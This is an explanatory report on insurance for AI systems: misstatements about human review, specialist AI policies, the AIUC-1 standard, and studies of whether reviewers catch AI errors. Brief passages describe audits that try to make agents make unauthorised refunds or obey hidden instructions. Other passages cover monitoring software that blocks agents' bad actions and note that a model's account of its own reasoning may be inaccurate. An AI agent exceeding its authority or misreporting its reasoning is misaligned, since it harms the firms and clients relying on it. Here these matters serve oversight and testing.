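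California may be an exception. The *California Code, Insurance Code*, published by FindLaw, covers representations about the future, which it calls "promissory", and allows an insurer to rescind the policy from the time one becomes false. If a court read "reviews every answer" as a promise for the whole year, the insurer could rescind from June. The firm would argue that it had only described its practice on the day it applied.

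An insurer can avoid this argument if the policy requires the firm to report changes. In England, section 11 might not help a firm that broke this requirement, because the section covers only terms that tend to reduce particular losses, and reporting a cut in reviews does not make the AI's answers more accurate.

Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* advises firms to date their answers about AI, because accurate answers soon become outdated, and to find out whether they must update them. The firm also has to correct its answer at renewal, because copying last year's form would put a false statement in a new application. An American insurer that learns of the sampling and renews anyway may lose its right to rescind, according to Miller Nash.

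### What would prove a review?

An insurer that alleges a false statement generally has to prove it. This is easy if the firm's system recorded that nobody opened 90% of the answers, but harder if every answer is marked as approved and the insurer suspects that nobody read them.

The log should first show who reviewed the draft, because a trainee who has never handled inheritance tax is poorly placed to check inheritance tax advice. It should also show how long the reviewer had the draft open, what they looked up and what they changed. Two hundred approvals in ten minutes would be hard to explain, but a long interval proves little by itself, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

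The record of rejections helps show whether the reviewer read the drafts and could refuse them. If 1% of the system's drafts contain an error that a competent accountant would notice, about 20 in a set of 2,000 should contain one. If the reviewer approved all 2,000 unchanged, either the system made unusually few errors that year or the reviewer was not reading the drafts. Emails in which a manager complained about delays or overruled a rejection would suggest that the reviewer had no power to refuse in practice.

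Good records can also hurt the firm, because the client's lawyers may obtain the same log and use a three-second approval to prove negligence. Errors-and-omissions insurance should cover that negligence unless the hasty approval also breached a policy condition. No published court decision appears to have examined such logs in an insurance dispute over AI.

### How a condition can produce empty approvals

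Suppose the firm sends 200 AI-drafted answers a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours of accountants' time, while just clicking "approve" takes three seconds each, or ten minutes in all. If the insurer looks only at the approvals, and only after a claim, the firm can appear to comply with almost no effort. A competitor that honestly marks most of its answers "not reviewed" creates evidence that it did not comply.

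The judge in *MOK v Argo* called certification without inspection "a commercial nonsense", so approval without review should not satisfy a condition that requires both. But a very limited review may be enough. The policy in that case did not specify how to inspect the pipes, and the judge thought the usual steps in the industry were enough. The inspectors had asked the terminal what the pipes had carried before, and the judge accepted that. Accountants have had little time to develop usual steps for checking a chatbot's tax advice.

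A better condition would describe the work, for example by requiring an accountant qualified in the relevant tax to compare the answer with current legislation, correct or reject it where necessary, and note the provision they checked. To keep the workload manageable, the insurer could require this only where a mistake might cost the client more than $10,000, and accept checks on a sample of the rest. If 20 of the 200 daily answers were above that threshold, checking those 20 would take five hours.

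The penalty for a missed review needs equally careful drafting. A clause could remove cover only for claims arising from the unchecked answer, or raise the deductible for those claims, and could let the firm prove a review by other evidence if the record is missing. One clause in *Lonham v Scotbeef* preserved cover if the warehouse company had taken "all reasonable and practicable steps" to comply. Similar wording would protect the accounting firm if one answer went unchecked despite a working review system, but not if its managers had decided to check only one answer in ten.

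Insurers could also inspect the records before a claim. The New Zealand law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts met its professional indemnity insurers in London and expects them to look increasingly for checks on whether firms have followed their own AI procedures (*AI risks*, 2025).

### Should firms promise to review everything?

Policyholders have a good argument against absolute promises. A firm that sends 50,000 answers a year will eventually fail to review one, however careful it is, and it buys errors-and-omissions insurance to cover such lapses. Ingram makes the related argument that, because most policies cover negligence, customers do not expect to lose their cover over an unintentional misstatement in an application.

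Insurers want firm promises because only the customer controls its daily practice. An underwriter cannot watch the accountants, so they need another way to tell careful firms from careless ones. A promise with consequences helps by discouraging careless firms from claiming to be careful. A vague promise of "appropriate oversight" would not do this, and the parties would argue after every loss about what was appropriate. If the insurer also has to pay when customers exaggerate their precautions, honest customers bear some of the cost through their premiums.

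The insurers' reasoning justifies a clear promise, but it need not be absolute. "Accountants check every answer worth more than $10,000 and a random tenth of the rest" is as easy to test against a log as "accountants check everything", and the firm can keep the first promise. Miller Nash advises applicants to attach an explanation when a form demands a "yes", "no", "always" or "never" that would be inaccurate. Following that advice, the accounting firm would disclose the one-in-ten sampling before buying the policy, and perhaps pay the extra $7,000.

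## What do specialist AI policies cover, and what do they ask for?

Insurers that sell AI-specific policies mostly ask for evidence about the system, such as test results, limits on its actions and logs of what it did. None of the main products appears to require a person to approve every decision. The products differ most in what triggers payment. A performance guarantee pays when a model fails to meet an agreed performance measure, a liability policy pays when somebody brings a claim against the customer, and an endorsement adds cover for AI events to a policy the customer already has.

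Whether insurance would cover the accounting firm's $400,000 loss depends on what triggers payment. If the firm's system answered 50,000 tax questions in a year and got only this one wrong, it was right 99.998% of the time, so a guarantee of 99% accuracy would pay nothing. A liability policy could pay the client's claim. An endorsement to the firm's cyber policy would probably pay only if a security failure had caused the wrong answer.

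### Performance guarantees

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI models since 2018, when it covered one that detects fraud, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its product, aiSure, comes in several versions. In one, a company that sells AI software guarantees a level of performance to its customer, and Munich Re pays if the software falls short. Another covers a business's own losses from AI that it built or bought. A third is in effect a liability policy and covers lawsuits, such as claims that a hiring tool discriminated.

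Suppose a software company sells the accounting firm a system that sorts invoices into tax categories. It guarantees 98% accuracy over a year and promises $50 for every error beyond the permitted 2%. The system sorts 100,000 invoices and gets 3,000 wrong, 1,000 more than the guarantee allows. The software company owes the accounting firm $50,000, and its insurer pays. Nobody has to prove negligence, and Munich Re stresses that its AI cover can pay without any legal liability.

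To price such a promise, Munich Re first examines how the company developed the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data or poor processes for updating and monitoring it. It then uses the model's past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short of the promise. The premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is.

With a large customer, the insurer is mainly covering the risk that the system's true error rate will change. If the invoice system's true error rate is 1.5%, chance alone will almost never push the observed rate above 2% over 100,000 invoices, because the random variation is only about 0.04 percentage points. Over 500 invoices, chance would do so about one time in seven, so a guarantee to a small customer needs a looser target.

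A reinsurance presentation from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describes two ways this can happen. It starts from the identity

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

where X is the input, here an invoice, and Y is the correct answer, here its tax category. In covariate shift, P(X) changes. The accounting firm might take on farmers as clients, and the system might rarely have seen farm invoices in training. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes. The invoices could stay the same while a new tax law moves some of them into a different category. Past performance is a poor guide to the future in either case, which is why the insurer also examines how the company updates and monitors the model.

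In a Munich Re case study, a bank wants to replace its human valuers altogether with its own AI models. The valuers had assessed properties before the bank lent money against them, and professional indemnity insurance had protected the bank against overvaluation. After reviewing the models, Munich Re covers the losses "if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made".

Here the insurer uses human performance as the benchmark and does not need a human reviewer. But this benchmark may be hard to apply. If the model values a house at $500,000 and human valuers would have valued it between $420,000 and $510,000, the bank would struggle to show that a person would have avoided the mistake. An agreed margin of error, tested on many houses, would be easier to enforce.

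Mosaic, a specialist insurer, sells aiSure guarantees to AI developers with limits of up to €15 million. Dennis Bertram, its head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that Mosaic sets the performance threshold separately for each risk. According to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, the guarantee complements a developer's cyber and technology errors-and-omissions policies, which continue to cover outages, data breaches and negligent deployment. A developer that buys only the guarantee would therefore lack cover for those risks.

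Some guarantees are much stricter than the one in the invoice example. The podcast Data Science Conversations describes Munich Re guarantees of 99.9% performance for a system that prevents card fraud and 100% accuracy for one that detects faults in solar panels. At 100%, a single missed fault would trigger payment. The podcast also mentions an AI house valuation system that caused losses of more than $300 million because it did not adjust when prices fell. Mosaic's maximum limit would have covered only about a twentieth of that.

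Under a performance guarantee, somebody has to find out how many of the model's outputs were wrong, but nobody has to approve them. For invoices, an accountant would probably check a random sample after the system has sorted them. This monitoring may be more informative than sign-off, because the accountant is measuring the error rate and has no deadline for releasing the work.

### Liability policies

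Armilla, a Toronto company, designs and sells AI policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's. It began with a warranty-style product developed with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer, according to InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance*. In April 2025 the two companies launched a liability policy for American businesses that covered claims worldwide. Insurance Journal reported that the policy covered AI hallucinations, model drift (declining performance over time) and other departures from expected behaviour, as well as the cost of defending claims.

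Like a guarantee, the policy depends on the AI's performance, but in a different way. Armilla AI's *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer* describes cover that is triggered when an AI application fails to perform as intended and causes damages. If the accounting firm had this policy, its client would first have to claim the $400,000. The firm would report the claim, and Armilla's insurers would check whether the AI had failed in a way the policy covers. If it had, they would pay for the firm's defence and any compensation, up to the limit.

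Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026. Armilla AI (2026) announced that the policy now covers incorrect decisions by AI agents, harmful content, property damage, privacy leaks without a hack, and some regulatory fines. It also covers "escalation errors", presumably such as an agent failing to refer a difficult case to a person. Armilla calls this an "all risks" policy, but its announcement does not list the exclusions, which buyers should read before relying on the name. The policy pays before the customer's traditional insurance.

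Each Armilla AI policy comes with an independent certification of the AI system and a risk report. Armilla draws on more than 500 AI evaluations for these, but does not mention human review as a requirement. The insurers that bear the risk include Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex, according to Armilla's page for AI vendors.

When a customer buys AI insurance separately, its insurers can argue about whether AI or something else caused a loss. Marsh's Nick Studer made a similar point about exclusions. Chaucer and Armilla responded in February 2026 with Vanguard AI, which combines Chaucer's cyber and technology errors-and-omissions policy with Armilla's AI policy. According to Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026), the policies contain pre-agreed rules for dividing a mixed loss by type of harm.

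Suppose a hacker breaks into the accounting firm, steals client records and tampers with the tax system. The theft costs $2 million, and wrong answers from the tampered system cost clients $3 million. If the loss is divided by type of harm, Chaucer's cyber policy would probably pay the $2 million and Armilla's AI policy the $3 million. The two policies have separate limits, $10 million for cyber and at least $25 million for AI, so a large AI loss would not use up the cyber cover. Chaucer has a stake in both policies, which gives it less reason to shift a claim from one to the other.

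The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US company launched in July 2025, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents create a bigger liability than earlier software because they promise to do the work for the customer. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million. AIUC described the insurers behind these policies only as "the world's most trusted".

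The insured party is the company that sells the AI agent. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with a live policy backed by AIUC's certification, according to *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone* on agentinsured-eu.pages.dev, a website that promotes agent insurance in Europe. The article compares the policy to insuring an employee. The comparison is loose because an insurer of employees normally pays for mistakes by anyone on the staff, while AIUC's certification applies to an agent it has tested. ElevenLabs' premium, limit and exclusions do not appear to be public.

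Lovable, whose AI agent builds software from a customer's description, received the same certification in August 2026. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable's customers are insured through Lloyd's against the failures that the standard is meant to prevent. Customers should check whether the policy names them as insured, which would let them claim on it directly. If it covers only Lovable, they may first have to establish that Lovable owes them money.

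About 80% of the people who build software with Lovable are not technical. Asking them to approve the code it generates would achieve little, because most could not spot a security flaw. AIUC's standard instead includes safeguards for the code, such as using safe database queries by default and checking that any outside software package Lovable recommends exists.

Klaimee, founded in 2026, insures AI agents in fields including accounting, law and healthcare. Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million* reports that Klaimee's cover applies when an agent "acts on its own". This condition reverses the usual preference for human review. If an accountant approved an agent's wrong answer, Klaimee could argue that the agent had not acted on its own, and the firm would have to claim on its errors-and-omissions policy. If that policy had an AI exclusion, the review might leave the firm without cover.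 Klaimee's policy wording would need to define "on its own".

FinTech Global's *Klaimee lands $5.5m to insure autonomous AI agents* describes Klaimee's product as an insurance-backed performance warranty, while Coverager calls it liability insurance. A buyer needs to know which description is right, because a warranty could pay without a lawsuit. Testudo also sells liability cover for AI, and its founders would let insurance replace human review.

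### Endorsements to existing policies

Insurers began adding cover for AI risks to existing policies before most specialist liability policies appeared. In March 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition introduced an endorsement that covers security failures caused by AI and payments induced by deepfakes. AXA XL followed in October with cyber cover for companies that build their own generative AI, including for attacks that corrupt its training data.

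Some endorsements mainly confirm what the policy may have covered already. If a hacker uses AI to break into a company, most cyber insurers would probably pay even without an endorsement. The customer gains certainty, which is valuable when other insurers are adding exclusions, but not necessarily more cover. AXA XL's endorsement goes further because it names losses, such as corrupted training data, that an ordinary cyber policy might not clearly include.

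More recent AI cover extends beyond cyber insurance. The London insurer CFC announced a programme of affirmative AI cover in June 2026 and added it to its intellectual property policy in September (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Other insurers have revised their forms to narrow cover, as Fenwick warned, so new AI wording can increase or reduce protection.

An endorsement normally leaves the main policy's conditions in place. If a cyber policy covers fraudulent payments only when an employee has phoned the supplier, an endorsement that adds cover for deepfakes may not remove that requirement.

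### What the AIUC-1 standard requires

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is the most detailed public account of what a specialist AI insurer looks for. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the standard's 15 July 2026 release. That release has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Each requirement contains controls that a company should have and others that are optional.

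Human review appears in several places, but AIUC treats it as optional or supplemental:

- Requirement C007, to flag high-risk outputs for human review, is optional.
- Requirement C009, to let users pause, stop or redirect the system, is optional.
- Human approval of sensitive actions, such as large payments, is a supplemental control within D003, on unsafe use of tools.
- Procedures for sending risky outputs to a person are a supplemental control within C005, on outputs that are risky for a particular agent.

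Even a company that chooses C007 might not have to show that anyone reviews the flagged outputs. The two core controls in myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, a third-party copy of the requirement, are a definition of "high-risk" and an automatic way to detect such outputs. The review procedure, with named reviewers and response times, is supplemental. By contrast, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, all seven data and privacy requirements were mandatory in the version it examined.

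AIUC-1 is stricter about approval of the system as a whole. The company should test the system and have a designated person approve its release. It should also name someone to approve important changes, such as a new model, the removal of a safeguard, or any change that moves test performance by about 10%. AIUC's filing does not label these requirements optional. A person must approve the agent and important changes to it, but need not approve each answer or action it produces.

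For those answers and actions, AIUC-1 relies mainly on technical controls. D003 tells companies to restrict agents to approved tools, limit how often they can act and how much they can spend, and log each use of a tool. These limits reduce the size of a loss even if they do not make mistakes less likely. For an agent that issues refunds, the most it can lose is roughly

largest loss = maximum refund × refunds per hour × hours until someone stops it

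If the accounting firm's agent can issue 20 refunds an hour of up to $500 each, and staff take three hours to notice a fault, the firm can lose up to $30,000. Cutting the maximum refund to $100 reduces that to $6,000. An insurer can check both limits before selling the policy, but it cannot know then how carefully an accountant will review the refunds.

The same method does not work for advice, because a single wrong answer can cost the client $400,000 and the accounting firm cannot cap what its clients do with its advice. For advice, AIUC-1 relies on safeguards such as requiring sources for factual claims, and on tests of how often the system makes things up. Human review remains most useful for work like this, where one output can cause a large loss that no technical limit can contain.

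### How the audits work, and what they can miss

The company that sells the agent picks an outside auditor accredited by AIUC, and the auditor examines the company's policies, settings and records. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, then reviews all the material and issues the certificate. The full audit is annual, with further technical tests every three months.

The quarterly tests cover attacks on the system, harmful or off-topic outputs, invented facts, misuse of tools, and other risks that matter to the customer. In an example from AIUC's filing, the risk is that an agent will make an unauthorised refund. The company shows its list of permitted tools, its spending limits and its logs. The tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report records what went wrong, how the company fixed it and whether the fix passed a second test.

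Klaimee scores agents using public data, 30 questions about governance, and more than 100 tests, and promises a decision within 24 hours. The tests check for known weaknesses, such as leaking data or obeying hidden instructions, so they can reveal a serious fault but don't show how often the agent will make an ordinary mistake. Even with randomly chosen tests, a clean result wouldn't prove that failures are rare, because an agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 in a row.

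A supplier can also change its model a day after the quarterly test. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a bank should reassess an AI system when its model, instructions, tools, permissions or human oversight change. It also favored records of what an agent did over the model's explanation of its reasoning, which may be inaccurate. Such records would help an insurer investigate a claim, but keeping a complete record of an agent's steps is only a supplemental control in AIUC-1.

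The certificate may not apply to the agent a customer uses. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. AIUC says in its filing that a supplier's certificate does not prove that a bank has set up the supplier's agent safely. Zeltser advises customers to identify what the auditor examined and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

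AIUC does not appear to have said publicly how the results reach the Lloyd's insurers, or how a failed quarterly test affects a policy. It handles both the certificate and the insurance, so it could easily pass on the results. However, an insurer that received only the certificate would know that the agent had passed, but not by how much.

### The alleged conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. If AIUC tests a company strictly, it might lose a customer for both the certificate and the policy. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Auditors may also be lenient with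 companies that can choose a different auditor next year.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused claims. This is a real difference from the rating agencies, which had no such exposure. How much it matters depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. If the insurers at Lloyd's pay nearly all the claims and AIUC mainly earns fees and commission, its incentive to sell certificates may be stronger than its incentive to refuse them. AIUC does not appear to have published how the losses are split. Claims can also arrive years after AIUC has collected its fees.

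The insurers have their own money at risk and could demand better tests or withdraw, which is a useful check on AIUC, but they would need the detailed results to use it well. In its filing, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and warned that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". This is another form of accumulation for an insurer, because if AIUC's tests miss a type of fault, every agent it has certified may have that fault.

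In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, began offering a joint certification with AIUC. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established framework for examining a company's general controls (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). This gives AIUC-1 the outside backing that Zeltser had found missing, but it would reduce the conflict of interest only if people independent of AIUC also took over the technical tests or the decision to issue a certificate.

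### Harbor's plan to block bad actions

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and put its own money behind the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It launched on 13 October 2026 with $10 million in funding (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026).

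If this works, Harbor's software would do the checking that a human reviewer might otherwise do. Suppose the accounting firm's agent tries to send a client a $40,000 refund when the client is owed $4,000. The software would have to recognise the mistake and stop the payment. If it didn't, Harbor would pay for the loss, presumably up to a limit.

The difficulty is telling bad actions from good ones. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a week, of which ten are bad, and the software catches 90% of the bad actions but also blocks 1% of the good ones. It would stop nine bad actions and about 100 good ones. Staff would have to review every blocked action, and with about eleven false alarms for every real one, they might start dismissing real ones too.

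Harbor might also want to block more actions than its customers would. An action with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss has an expected cost of $100. If the action is worth $300 to the customer, the customer should go ahead. But Harbor would pay for the loss without sharing in the $300, so it would save money by blocking the action. The risk of losing customers would restrain Harbor, and a contract could specify who decides in borderline cases.

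Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents* reports that Harbor will measure the risk in real time. Unlike an insurer that relies on an annual application form, Harbor could therefore see how often agents attempt dangerous actions, including those that never lead to a claim. Insurers complain that they cannot see how customers use AI, and these records would help if Harbor's customers agreed to the monitoring. So far Harbor has only announced a plan, and it does not appear to have published a record of the actions it has blocked or reported paying a claim.

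### A person at each decision, or evidence about the system?

The table compares what the companies have announced. Their private policy wordings may ask for more.

| Provider | Evidence before the sale | Checks while the system runs | Human approval of each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Development process and past performance | Results against the agreed target | Not announced |
| Armilla | Independent certification | Not announced | Not announced |
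| AIUC | Audit and technical tests | Quarterly tests, action limits and logs | Supplemental, for sensitive actions |
| Klaimee | Public data, 30 questions and over 100 tests | Not announced | Not announced |
| Harbor | Not announced | Continuous monitoring and automatic blocking | Not announced |

These companies have a commercial reason not to insist on human review. As Armilla's Phil Dawson pointed out, their customers buy AI largely to replace human review. By contrast, traditional professional indemnity insurers' customers already employ the accountants or lawyers who would do the reviewing.

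Evidence about the system also suits an underwriter better in some ways. An underwriter can examine a spending limit or a test result before setting the terms, but usually sees a sign-off only after something has gone wrong. Repeating a test every three months is also easier than finding out whether reviewers have become careless. But tests find the failures somebody thought to test for, while a good accountant may notice that an answer looks odd for a reason nobody anticipated.

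The two approaches can work together. The accounting firm could let its agent make small refunds within strict limits, and have an accountant approve any refund above $10,000 and read any tax answer that could lose a client a large sum. AIUC-1 allows this but does not require it. An insurer that wanted to require it would have to add its own condition, and none of the specialist insurers appears to have announced one so far.

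### How much of this insurance exists?

Outsiders cannot yet tell how well these policies work. Munich Re has the longest record, with customers in several industries since 2018, but neither it nor the newer companies appear to have published the number sold, total premiums, or claims paid for these policies. Armilla's figure of 500 is for evaluations, not policies. The public evidence for AIUC includes two named customers, ElevenLabs and Lovable, while the evidence for Klaimee and Harbor is mainly launch and funding announcements.

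Investors are more enthusiastic than that evidence alone justifies. AIUC raised $15 million in 2025 and another $40 million by September 2026. That month, Neely (2026) argued in *AIUC $40m* that insurance would discipline the use of AI faster than any government framework. That could happen if insurers charged much more for badly controlled agents or refused to cover them, but outsiders can't check whether they do without published premiums or rejection rates.

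Evidence of demand also comes more from surveys than from sales figures. Armilla cites a Geneva Association survey in which 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers reported a need for dedicated generative AI cover, and adds that large companies are starting to require such insurance from their AI suppliers. A buyer who wants cover may still reject the price or the exclusions. Contract requirements are stronger evidence, because a supplier that must prove it has AI insurance to win a customer will probably buy some. But it may choose the cheapest policy that satisfies the customer and pay little attention to what the policy covers.

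## Does human sign-off reduce losses, and does it lower the premium?

People who check AI output catch some of its errors, miss others and add a few of their own, so human review reduces losses in some kinds of work and may increase them in others. No insurer appears to have published a premium discount for it. The evidence on errors comes from experiments and one large medical trial. None of these counted insurance claims, so an underwriter has to estimate how many errors would have led to a claim and what each claim would have cost.

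### When does a reviewer improve on the AI?

An insurer deciding whether to require human review needs to compare an AI system under human review with the same system running alone. Many studies instead test whether AI helps staff by comparing people who have it with people who don't, so they don't show whether human review improves on the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an accountant does when approving a draft. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

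People and AI working together beat either working alone by 0.46 standard deviations on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. Both tasks had the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Errors per 100, AI alone | Errors per 100, person with AI |
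|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 27 | 31 |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 27 | 10 |

If every error cost the same, requiring a person to decide would raise an insurer's losses by about 15% in the hotel review task and cut them by 63% in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

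Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

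AI agents did the searching and data extraction for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one accounting firm. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies produced the same pattern, which makes it hard to dismiss. The pattern suggests that the case for sign-off weakens as AI becomes better than the people checking it.

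The update also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a job. For example, an accountant might establish the client's circumstances and leave the AI to apply the tax rules. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

There is a good argument for keeping a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI. The averages in the meta-analyses do not weight errors by cost, which is what matters most to an insurer. Suppose an accountant wrongly changes four of the AI's correct answers, costing clients $500 each, but catches one mistake that would have cost $50,000. The firm's accuracy falls, but so do its losses, by $48,000. Reviewers who are good at catching very expensive errors could be worth having even if they are mediocre at everything else. The meta-analyses cannot show whether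 such reviewers are common.

### How often do reviewers accept a wrong answer?

Seeing an AI's wrong answer first can lead a person to make the same mistake, which researchers call over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) measured this in decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, people who saw only the label also got the answer wrong: 66% of the time for tutors and 76% for members of the public. People who saw no AI suggestions also made mistakes, but significantly less often. If accountants performed like these tutors, their sign-off would stop about a third of the AI's errors.

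Doctors also follow wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. They were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 20% to 46% of the time when it was wrong. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. It adds that junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer to the AI more when its answer is hard to check.

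An underwriter would therefore learn more by asking who reviews the work and how they could discover an error than by asking whether anyone reviews it. A trainee approving advice on an obscure tax relief is especially unlikely to catch a mistake, because the trainee has little experience and the advice is hard to check.

The information shown on the approval screen also matters. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged statements on which the AI was unsure. Showing them the AI's verdict helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing them only the evidence the AI had collected helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

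*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also focused on questions where the AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of these 122 questions wrong. Some participants saw its two most likely answers, while others answered smaller sub-questions without seeing its answers. The people who saw its answers did 25.1 percentage points better when the AI was right but no better when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

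Firms are most likely to send reviewers the doubtful answers, so a screen that shows a finished answer above an "approve" button is a poor way to review them. If the screen first shows the relevant tax provision and the client's figures, reviewers should miss fewer errors, which would probably mean fewer claims. An insurer could inspect that screen before selling the policy, which is easier than finding out later how carefully someone read a draft.

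Reviewers may not realise how much they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. The participants were confident in work that contained hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. A reviewer's sincere statement that the work was sound would therefore be weak evidence that claims are unlikely.

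*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for human review. People checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant does not respond. Those working without AI did worse than the AI on every requirement. Those who saw the AI's recommendations followed some wrong ones but caught most of them, and they did better than the AI alone on most requirements. The result may differ from the tutoring study's because a list of separate requirements gives reviewers something definite to look for. For an insurer of lawyers, this suggests that a structured check could prevent claims even where the AI is better than an unaided person.

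### How often do reviewers spoil a correct answer?

Reviewers can also reject good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone. The doctors apparently made little use of answers that would have helped them. A later trial found a modest improvement.

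The better the AI is, the more these overrides matter. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors, the reviewer must spoil fewer than about one in 250 correct answers. If the AI is wrong five times in 100,000 and the reviewer still corrects 40% of its errors, the limit is about one in 50,000, and few people doing repetitive work are that reliable.

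A reviewer who refuses to send an AI's answer, or asks a colleague about it, does less damage than one who rewrites it. An insurer could therefore ask firms to have a second person approve any rewrite. That would add little work if reviewers changed few answers.

Firms may also find it easier to claim for errors that reviewers introduce. If a policy excludes AI losses, the firm has its strongest case when the record shows that a person made the mistake (see the section on exclusions). The insurer could then owe nothing when an accountant misses an AI error, but have to pay when the accountant changes a correct AI answer to a wrong one.

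### What did the Swedish mammography trial show?

The largest recent trial, in Sweden's breast screening programme, measured missed cancers, which are much closer to a malpractice claim than a wrong answer in an experiment is. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results.

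The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, as is normal practice. In the other, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

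| Result | Two radiologists, no AI | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected, as a share of all cancers | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The first two rows come from epocrates, a medical reference service, and the third from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were roughly 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, but the result showed that the AI-supported method was no worse. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization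 on cancer screening*.

These results should reassure insurers of radiologists, because a woman may sue if screening misses her cancer. But the results don't translate directly into claims, because some interval cancers were not visible on the earlier scan, and a patient generally has to show that the radiologist was negligent, not just that the cancer was present.

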